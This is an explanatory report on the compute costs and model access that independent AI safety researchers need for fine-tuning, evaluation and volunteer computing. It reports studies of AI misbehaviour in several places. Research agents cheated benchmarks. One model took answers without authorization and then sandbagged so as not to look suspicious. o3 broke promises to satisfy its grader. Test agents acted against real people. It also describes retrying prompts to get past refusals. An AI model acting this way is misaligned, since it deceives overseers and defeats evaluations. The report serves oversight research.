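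Outside researchers will soon lose access to the fine-tuning service used to produce the original GPT-4o result. OpenAI closed it to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs after January 6, 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and all their fine-tuned versions will shut down on January 14, although some customers may be able to arrange continued access. Researchers without that access will have no ordinary way to repeat the experiment or examine the models it produced.

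Several companies now sell fine-tuning of open-weight models as a service. The best documented service is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab. *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes its four functions: generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the result. The researcher's own computer runs the training program and calls these functions, while Tinker manages the GPUs. Tinker trains only adapters and leaves the model's original weights frozen. Because those weights are the same for every customer, one loaded copy of a model can serve many training runs, much as NDIF's users share one copy for interpretability.

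Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate prices for tokens the model writes and tokens it trains on. Applied to the two examples above, they give these bills, leaving out the smaller charges for reading the problems and storing results:

| Model | Total parameters | Fine-tuning, 3 million tokens | Reinforcement learning, 205 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | $2 | $360 |
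| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | $12 | $2,000 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $4.50 | $510 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $96 | $11,700 |

Holding Kimi K3.1 Pro (last row) at 16 bits takes nine eight-GPU servers, yet a researcher can fine-tune it for less than $100. Renting almost entirely removes the memory problem for ordinary fine-tuning of this size.

It also brings new restrictions. None of Tinker's four functions reads activations, so a researcher who wants to look inside the trained model has to download the adapter and find other machines to run it on. For large models, that brings back the memory problem. Adapters are also the method that gave the unusual result in Oxford. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that they often produce lower-quality models than full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines maintains that its version can match full fine-tuning. Even if the two methods perform equally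 well on the training task, the resulting models can behave differently in other situations, which matters for safety research.

Tinker also withdraws models quickly. In June 2026 it retired all its Llama models, including the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 that NDIF keeps ready. Researchers can still download those weights and repeat their experiments on other hardware, which they cannot do with GPT-4o. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers a similar service for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, so outsiders don't depend on a single supplier.

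Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. At current prices, the full amount would pay for about 4,000 of the table's fine-tuning runs on Qwen3.8-27B, or four of its reinforcement learning runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company chooses the recipients at its sole discretion.

### AI agents as researchers

When a fine-tuning run costs a few dollars, the researcher's time is the main expense. AI agents could reduce it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to fix these problems in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

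For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. A separate program then scored the new model on three to five benchmarks, measuring how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

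share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also had to avoid a clear loss of general ability.

On all ten problems, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the agents had an advantage because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts per problem, while the humans had one try and up to eight hours.

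The fixes may also have weakened instruction-following. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost ability passed the fixes because it had too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

### Does cheap research labor make compute scarcer?

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour. If a rented H200 costs $3 an hour, keeping one busy accounts for 2 percent of the combined cost of labor and computing for a human researcher, compared with 43 percent for an agent.

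The total is still small for models of this size. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. Training and scoring 150 methods takes at most 150 GPU-hours, or $450 at the assumed price, excluding the cost of any AI models that grade the answers. Many independent groups could afford that, and the code is public. Most would have to buy the agents' time from a company like Anthropic, though open-weight agents are starting to do similar work. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports a company demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small prepared the data, compared training plans and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426.

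GPUs make up a larger share of the cost with larger models, because more of them are needed while an agent's hourly price stays the same. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. Its weights take 144 GB at 16 bits, slightly more than one H200 holds. If each agent kept two H200s busy, the GPUs would cost about $12,000 and the agents $8,000.

Anthropic is short of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. But a university group may have only one eight-GPU server, which eight AI agents could keep busy day and night. For problems with a reliable score, compute is therefore likely to become a tighter limit than staff for outside groups, and access to a larger pool would lead fairly directly to more results.

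Many safety problems have no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors argue that automated research on these problems could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Even with fixed benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. More GPUs would not help a group that lacks the people to check its agents' work.

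### The training that outsiders cannot reproduce

Frontier companies use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, such as writing and testing software for hours. If each attempt in the earlier example ran to 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, one modest run on Tinker would cost about $270,000 for Qwen3.8-27B and $1.2 million for Kimi K3.1 Pro, not counting failed runs. Some groups have tried reinforcement learning over the internet because separate machines can generate the attempts independently, but someone still has to supply the GPU-hours.

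Even with more money, independent groups could not buy the companies' training tasks, grading programs or intermediate model versions. Chen and colleagues could let an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 only because they had access to it through Anthropic. OpenAI once sold outsiders reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model for $100 per hour of training, but customers used their own tasks, so they could not see what OpenAI's training had done.

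Faults that researchers induce deliberately may differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but not the broad malice that training on insecure code had produced. Researchers need to examine a company's model to learn whether the company's own training has caused faults like these.

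## Can independent groups evaluate the strongest models?

An outside group needs money and the owner's permission to test a closed model, or computers to run an open-weight model on if it wants to test one independently. The amount of money or number of computers depends on the kind of test.

### From question sets to long agent tasks

In the simplest evaluation, a model answers each question in a set once, and a program checks its answers against known ones. By the compute rule, running Llama 3 405B on 1,000 questions, at 500 tokens each including the answer, takes about 22 GPU-minutes. If the model reasons for another 10,000 tokens before each answer, the run takes nearly eight GPU-hours.

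Agent evaluations are much longer. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step, the model reads the record of everything it has done so far and chooses an action. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 400,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model has read about 40 million tokens in total because it rereads the whole record at each step. Providers usually charge less for rereading because they can store the results of processing the earlier text, but long tasks remain expensive.

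*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind a public ranking of agents, compares each agent's accuracy with its cost. Using the leaderboard's data, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 in fees. The 242 runs in the data cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each on average. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) gives costs for 555 tasks in simulated business software.

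The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published costs for a harder kind of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In this test, an agent attempts a long attack on a simulated computer network, called a "cyber range". One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

| Test | Model | Cost |
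|---|---|---|
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, all 555 tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | $4.77 |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, all 555 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | $191 |
| AISI cyber range, one run of 100 million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 |
| AISI cyber range, one run of 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 |
| AISI cyber range, one run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |

The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on the model being tested. Claude Opus 5 cost 40 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna on the same business tasks and scored only two points higher, 82.7 percent against 80.7. With 555 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so one run cannot firmly establish which model is better. The business-task costs exclude the models that simulate users and grade the results. AISI's cost figures use developers' advertised prices, and the actual cost of running the open models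 may differ.

Safety researchers often look for rare behavior, which raises costs because it takes many runs to find. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At the cyber range prices, those runs would cost about $3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $255,000 with Claude Opus 4.6. Many independent groups could afford the DeepSeek runs, but very few could afford the Claude runs without free access from the developer.

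### Keeping test agents under control

An agent with internet access can do harm online. In August 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people, and the institute then added safeguards to its testing. Stan (2026) also notes in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that AISI's testers have caught agents taking actions nobody had asked for.

Any group that tests capable agents runs this risk. To reduce it, the group has to restrict what an agent can reach, watch its actions as they happen and be able to stop it quickly. This takes staff time as well as equipment. The restrictions can also make the test less realistic, because an agent cut off from the internet can't show how it would behave there.

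METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, reported in an August 2026 security update that an initial scan of its past tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). In March, however, someone stole a key to METR's account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. Evaluators that hold results from unreleased models or a company's confidential data are attractive targets, so a company has good reason to refuse access to a group with weak security.

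### What scattered machines can do

Most evaluations split easily into separate jobs. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. None of the 350 attempts per model needed the result of another, so a pool with 350 suitable machines could run them all at once. Each machine would receive a task and send back a record of the agent's work. Even a 400,000-token record is only about 1.6 megabytes of text, which a typical home connection can upload in less than a second.

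Memory again limits which models a pool can test this way. A home GPU can hold a compressed 14-billion-parameter model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for it. Several universities could each run a copy of K3.1 Pro and split the tasks, but a home computer could only run the agent's simulated environment.

When a closed model is being tested, a pool can contribute only the computing for the test environment, such as simulated websites and networks. These run on ordinary processors and cost little compared with the model. Volunteers' home computers are a poor place to run hacking tests, because an agent that escaped the simulation would be on somebody's private network.

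### Levels of access

Permission comes in several forms, and a company can grant one without the others.

| What the outsider gets | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The public interface | How the released product behaves with its safeguards on |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse |
| The model's full reasoning | Whether it mentions a test, a grader or a plan to cheat |
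| Fine-tuning | Whether safeguards survive further training, and how beliefs affect behavior |
| Activations or weights | Which internal patterns accompany a behavior, and whether changing them changes it |
| Training checkpoints | When a tendency appeared during training |
| Internal data and staff interviews | How the company uses its models, and whether its records support its public claims |

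A low score through the public interface is hard to interpret because the model may have been unable to do the task or may have refused it. Removing the safeguards lets evaluators tell which happened, and outsiders can usually do this themselves with open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and an evaluator who reads only the answer can miss the most important evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorization, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The submitted solution alone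 would have looked like ordinary, imperfect work.

However, models do not always write down their reasons. In tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. In 39 to 42 percent, the model's final action served the grader's preferences. So in at least 7 percent, the model served those preferences without explicitly reasoning about the grader. Activations might reveal such cases, but shared services like NDIF offer activations only for open-weight models.

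The length of access also matters. METR (2026) had ten business days to use Claude Mythos 5.1 and see its reasoning before Anthropic released it. METR ran a small number of tests, including one on open-ended research and one on speeding up a model's training. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Such an evaluation adds an outside judgment but depends heavily on the company's own measurements.

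### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much closer access to Anthropic's work in a separate, longer assessment. It examined whether AI was speeding up AI development, which no public test can show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment between August 12 and October 29. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that labor would cost about $165,000, more than three times the fees for all 242 leaderboard runs.

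METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

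The access let METR check a public statement against private evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of a factor just below two, with the possibility that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

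Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

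Disclosing the redactions helps, but readers still lack the removed evidence. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them, so another expert might have read it differently. METR also worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores.

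Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so trusted evaluators should see it and publish their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of such risks is too young for this. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may score well only because its training taught it to game the tests. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they must rely on judgments they can't examine.

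Cotra's objection is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as much of it was here. Anthropic could partly address the objection without publishing secrets by giving a second evaluator the same material and having the two teams draw conclusions separately. Anthropic already works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others.

The terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier and much lighter review, for which METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report and the company could veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to *Anthropic is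 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). An evaluator that depends on this free access has something to lose if a company ends the relationship.

### An experiment that needed OpenAI's checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues worked at Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception, and at OpenAI. They studied reward-seeking, a possible side effect of reinforcement learning. During this training, a grader (usually an automated program) scores the model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

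To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

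effect of the grader = promises broken when the grader rewards completion − promises broken when the grader rewards honesty

A version of o3 from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time in the first case and 9 percent in the second, a difference of 78 points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, a difference of 16 points. The model's tendency to follow the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied.

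Comparing two fine-tuned copies helps control for side effects of the documents. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than it had before fine-tuning, probably because the documents talked so much about honesty. With only one copy, the researchers could have mistaken that drop for an effect of the grader.

An outsider with only a public interface could describe the grader's preferences in the prompt instead. Højmark and colleagues argue that this would work badly because the model may not believe an implausible claim in a prompt, and a capable model may recognize the situation as a test. When they tried a similar setup on GPT-5.5, the model in one example identified the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

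The experiment therefore needed permission to fine-tune the model and access to intermediate versions, called checkpoints, from a training run without safety training. No amount of pooled GPU time could have provided either. Testing only the finished o3 would not have shown that the tendency grew during training.

Part of the method works on open models. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has released. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behavior toward the grader's wishes by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes about 60 GB and fits on one H100, so a university group could repeat this comparison, though fine-tuning would need more memory.

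Højmark and colleagues could publish their method and results in detail, but an independent group would need OpenAI's help to repeat the o3 experiment. METR's conclusions are harder to check, even without trying to repeat the work, because so much of the evidence is missing.

### When a government withholds permission

In September 2026, AISI temporarily lost early access to some of the newest American models for reasons unrelated to computing power. Leading companies had voluntarily let the institute test models before release. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that US reviewers should go first because the companies were American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

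Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. When it announced the model, it said that only a set of US organizations could use it and that it was working with the government to widen access, including to international partners, as quickly as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment on the White House's request. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the request became public, and US officials reportedly wanted to review the new models before foreign partners did.

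The US government reversed its position in October, so American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration, as the Telegraph first reported on October 11 (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing before release would continue and that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. Neither company had publicly explained its plans by then.

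The reversal removed an obstacle, but it did not oblige any company to share a model. Narayan warned that a country relying on other people's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI is reportedly the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. If AISI can lose access within weeks, a university group has no stronger claim to access, even with a large cluster.

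### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

Once researchers download an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw their access, so it matters how far these models lag behind closed ones. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

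These figures cover only hacking, and AISI considers its cyber range evidence weaker because it has fewer ranges. But Epoch AI's general estimate of about four months is similar. With a lag this short, an independent group that learns of a worrying ability in a closed model can expect to study a comparable open model within a year, often before a long research project would have finished. It can inspect and retrain the open model for as long as it likes, whereas OpenAI will soon remove GPT-4o, a closed model, from its fine-tuning service.

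The lag could easily grow again. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models that came before those jumps. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). If no open model matched Mythos Preview until December 2026, the lag would be eight months.

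When progress is faster, a lag of the same number of months also means a larger gap in capability. If other leading companies have sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR measured on Anthropic's index, four to seven months now bring about as much improvement as eight to thirteen months did before. AISI measures the lag from a model's public release, but companies use new models internally before then and never release some of them, so outsiders are further behind the most capable existing models than the comparison suggests.

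An open model several months behind the strongest closed models is still a useful substitute for them in research on what models can do. If GLM-5.2 can carry out part of a network attack, defenders can use it to learn how such attacks unfold and which protections stop them. An open model is much less useful for studying what a particular closed model tends to do. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 have similar hacking skills, but different companies trained them on different data and with different graders, so a study of GLM-5.2 can't establish whether Anthropic's training made Claude more likely to deceive its users.

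Independent researchers can use pooled machines to develop an evaluation on open models, find out where it fails and measure how many runs it needs. Someone with access to a closed model can then run the finished evaluation on it, which costs far less than developing the evaluation on that model from the start.

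## What does volunteer computing show about donated machines?

Researchers have used idle home computers since 1996, at first to find prime numbers and crack test ciphers. Two later projects, SETI@home and Folding@home, ran long enough to show which calculations suit donated machines and how long people keep donating them.

### Work units and duplicate results

SETI@home, based at the University of California, Berkeley, searched recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope for signals from other civilizations. Korpela and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, describe how the project's servers cut the recordings into "workunits", each with 107 seconds of data from a narrow band of frequencies. A volunteer's computer downloaded a workunit, searched it for several kinds of signal without needing results from any other volunteer's computer, and sent back a short list of detections. Each workunit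 took about nine minutes on a typical home GPU and more than two hours on an ordinary processor.

Folding@home's problem was harder to divide, because each step in a simulation of a moving protein depends on the one before. When the project began in October 2000, one processor could simulate about a nanosecond of movement per day, so a few microseconds would have taken decades, according to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009). The researchers had to reformulate the problem before volunteers could help. They developed algorithms that replace one long simulation with many short, independent ones, according to the project's paper *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*.

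In 2005, SETI@home moved to BOINC, a free platform on which any research group can set up a server and offer work to volunteers. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019), who created the platform, explains how it deals with wrong results, which can come from faulty hardware or from volunteers who fake work to climb the rankings. BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their results match. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. Different processors round numbers differently, so SETI@home allowed small discrepancies, such as 1 percent in a signal's power.

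Running every task twice to check the results wastes half the computing power. BOINC therefore keeps a record of each computer's results and only occasionally checks the work of reliable computers, which reduced SETI@home's loss to a few percent.

In some simulations, small rounding differences grow until two correct results no longer match. For these simulations, BOINC can send both copies of a job to computers of the same type. Similarly, a tiny rounding difference in a language model can change one token, and all the text after it may then be different.

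### How long volunteers stayed

Anderson recalls in heise's *SETI@home publishes results from 21 years of distributed computing* that SETI@home's organizers planned for 50,000 volunteers and soon had a million. Worldwide media coverage lasted about a year, and participation then declined. The number of active computers fell from 350,000 in 2006 to 140,000 in 2020, when the project stopped sending out work. Its computing rate still rose sixfold over those years because the remaining machines were much faster.

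At the end of 2018, BOINC as a whole had about 200,000 volunteers with 700,000 devices. Intel, Samsung and the phone maker HTC had all promoted their own versions of the program without producing a lasting increase in volunteers. Most volunteers were middle-aged men who worked in information technology.

Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021). It is still running, and Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports new work on cancer and Ebola. But the volunteers who joined during the pandemic seem to have left. One long-standing team had 1,481 active users on its busiest day in April 2020, according to StefanR5R in *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*. In January 2026 it had about 40 a day, according to a thread of the same title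 (2026) on another forum, but was on course for its most productive month ever. One team may not be typical, and the project's points are only a rough measure of computing. Still, SETI@home saw the same shift towards fewer people contributing faster machines.

SETI@home also collected results faster than its scientists could use them. Volunteers' computers reported twelve billion possible signals, and until about 2016 the team did not know how to analyze them. Finding a persistent source required comparing detections from the whole survey, which volunteers' computers could not do because they processed one workunit at a time. According to the companion paper by Anderson, Werthimer and colleagues (2025), also titled *SETI@home*, the team made these comparisons on a cluster in Hanover, Germany, and then examined the thousand most promising signals by hand. A safety project that asked volunteers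 for a million test transcripts would need a similar plan for reading them.

### Could Folding@home's computers have trained a large model?

At its peak in April 2020, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Epoch AI calculates what a network of that size could do in a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is similar to the training compute of GPT-4 or Llama 3. Matching Folding@home's rate would take about 8,100 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed, less than half a percent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

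The calculation shows how much arithmetic volunteers can supply, but they could not have used that arithmetic to train such a model. At 16 bytes per weight, training Llama 3 405B would take about 6,500 GB of memory, or at least 270 home GPUs with 24 GB each. Those GPUs would have to exchange activations and gradients throughout the run, whereas Folding@home's computers could work for hours without communicating.

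Even if every participant's machine could hold a complete copy of the model, home connections would be too slow for ordinary training, which combines everyone's gradients after each step. For a model with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI estimates that one exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection, and a full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges. Developers have since found ways to exchange far less data, which Folding@home never needed to do. The estimate also assumes that volunteers would keep up their peak effort for more than three months.

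### Volunteers and neural networks

Some machine learning work can be split among volunteers as easily as a telescope recording. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that began in 2018, learns from games it plays against itself. Volunteers' computers download the current network, play games with it and upload the moves. The games are independent of each other, so slow connections hardly matter. Training the next version does need fast connections, and the project does that in one place on its own machines.

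MLC@Home (Machine Learning Comprehension) used BOINC to train many small, separate networks that researchers could compare. This work is closer to safety research, since studying how training settings affect behavior also requires many models that differ in known ways.

Training a single model together is harder. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other volunteers to train a model for Bengali, which had few language models. Each device processed examples at its own pace. Once the group had processed enough for an update, the devices averaged their gradients and applied the same update to their copies of the model. Fast machines could contribute more examples than slow ones, and the run continued when a machine dropped out.

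The volunteers used 91 devices over eight days, usually with 15 to 35 active at a time. Some of these were free cloud machines, and the organizers added 16 rented GPUs, so home computers did not do all the work. The run was 1.8 times as fast as ordinary training on eight V100s, data-center GPUs from 2017. The finished model classified Bengali news articles with 92.0 percent accuracy, slightly better than the 90.1 percent of XLM-R, a much larger model trained on 500 data-center GPUs. It was slightly worse than XLM-R at recognizing names.

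This worked partly because the model had only 17 million parameters and used the same weights in every layer, so the volunteers did a lot of computing for each number they exchanged. A full set of gradients takes up about 68 megabytes at 32 bits, which a 60-megabit-per-second connection can upload in nine seconds. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same upload would take over an hour. Later projects have trained models of that size over the internet, but only by compressing or postponing the exchanges.

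CrowdGPT, a community project from 2026, is trying something similar with a larger model. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* gives the model's size as about 657 million parameters in one place and 502 million in another, and the layer sizes it lists add up to the larger figure. The published weights are random starting values for participants to download and train together, so this release cannot yet write coherent text.

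Even a successful run would be small. At a common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, it would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the compute rule, which an eight-GPU server could complete in six hours. The project is more interesting to safety researchers as a test of whether strangers can train a model together than as a source of models to study.

### Sharing a model too large for one home

Petals, the volunteer network that NDIF's team compared with its own service, splits a model's layers across volunteers' machines, which pass activations from one to the next to produce each token. According to BigScience's *Petals*, the network generates up to 6 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B and up to 4 with Falcon 180B when it handles one text at a time. Users can also read the activations and fine-tune the model.

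At 6 tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer takes 28 minutes, so long agent tasks are impractical. Reading activations is quicker because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. For the experiment with 5,000 short statements on Llama 3 405B, each volunteer would have to pass on about 3.3 GB of data, which takes seven minutes at 60 megabits per second. The volunteers can send their data at the same time. Passing on the data for a full-size dictionary, with 8 billion tokens, would take more than a year.

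Petals supports Llama 3.1 up to 405 billion parameters, but the project's site lists no newer models. Even when these models are recent enough for a study, NDIF offers American researchers the same kind of access over faster connections. Petals would be most useful to people NDIF does not accept.

Mesh LLM is a more recent program for sharing models in this way. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes three ways to answer a request: run the model on the user's own machine, send the request to another machine that has the model loaded, or split the model's layers between several machines. The program's catalog has more than 40 models, with up to 235 billion parameters. McKelvey, who works for the company that makes the program's networking software, gives no speeds. Users access Mesh LLM as an ordinary text service, which is enough for evaluations but not for reading activations. However, several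 university groups could join their workstations in a private network to avoid relying on strangers.

Other volunteers don't split models across machines. *The KoboldAI Horde* describes a network in which a single home computer generates the whole text for each request and returns it. This limits the size of the model but needs very little communication. *Stable Horde* describes the network's later form, which also generates images and has the support of the nonprofit Haidra.

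### Safety work for home computers

Evaluations of small open models come closest to SETI@home's workunits. A home GPU with 24 GB of memory can hold a model with about 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If researchers wanted 3,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each to look for a rare behavior in a 14-billion-parameter model, 300 home computers generating 40 tokens per second each would finish in about 42 minutes.

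Checking the results would also take fairly little computing time. The project's server could run a returned text through the model, which is much faster than generating the text, and see whether the model would plausibly have chosen each token. The server would have to use the same compressed version of the model as the volunteers.

Fine-tuning suits volunteers when the experiment consists of many small runs. A volunteer network could test hundreds of combinations of rank and learning rate, the adapter settings that changed Drake and Eberstadt's results. A high-end gaming GPU has about a sixth of an H100's speed, so it could train an adapter for a 14-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens in about an hour and a half. It could fully fine-tune only models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The server can easily test how a returned adapter behaves, but that test doesn't show whether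 the volunteer used the right settings, so the server would have to repeat some of the runs.

Most interpretability experiments on small models are too short to be worth distributing, but training small dictionaries is an exception. A gaming GPU would need about 90 minutes to collect activations for 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, and the data would fit on many home disks. Each volunteer could train a dictionary with different settings and send back only the result.

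Renting GPUs for these jobs is cheap. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 3,000 test runs would cost at most about $260 on an H100, and a thousand of the adapter runs about $700. A volunteer network also costs money because someone has to write the software, run the server and answer volunteers' questions. Anderson put the cost of a typical large BOINC project at about $100,000 a year. He estimated that renting the same computing power from Amazon in 2018 would have cost 420 times as much. Now $100,000 rents almost four H100s for a year, which can match such a project's 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use.

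Home GPUs have also improved. If volunteers leave their machines available 60 percent of the time, as Anderson assumed for desktops, about 40 high-end gaming GPUs would equal four H100s. A safety project would therefore need several hundred committed volunteers, and enough work to keep their machines busy, before it was clearly better than renting.

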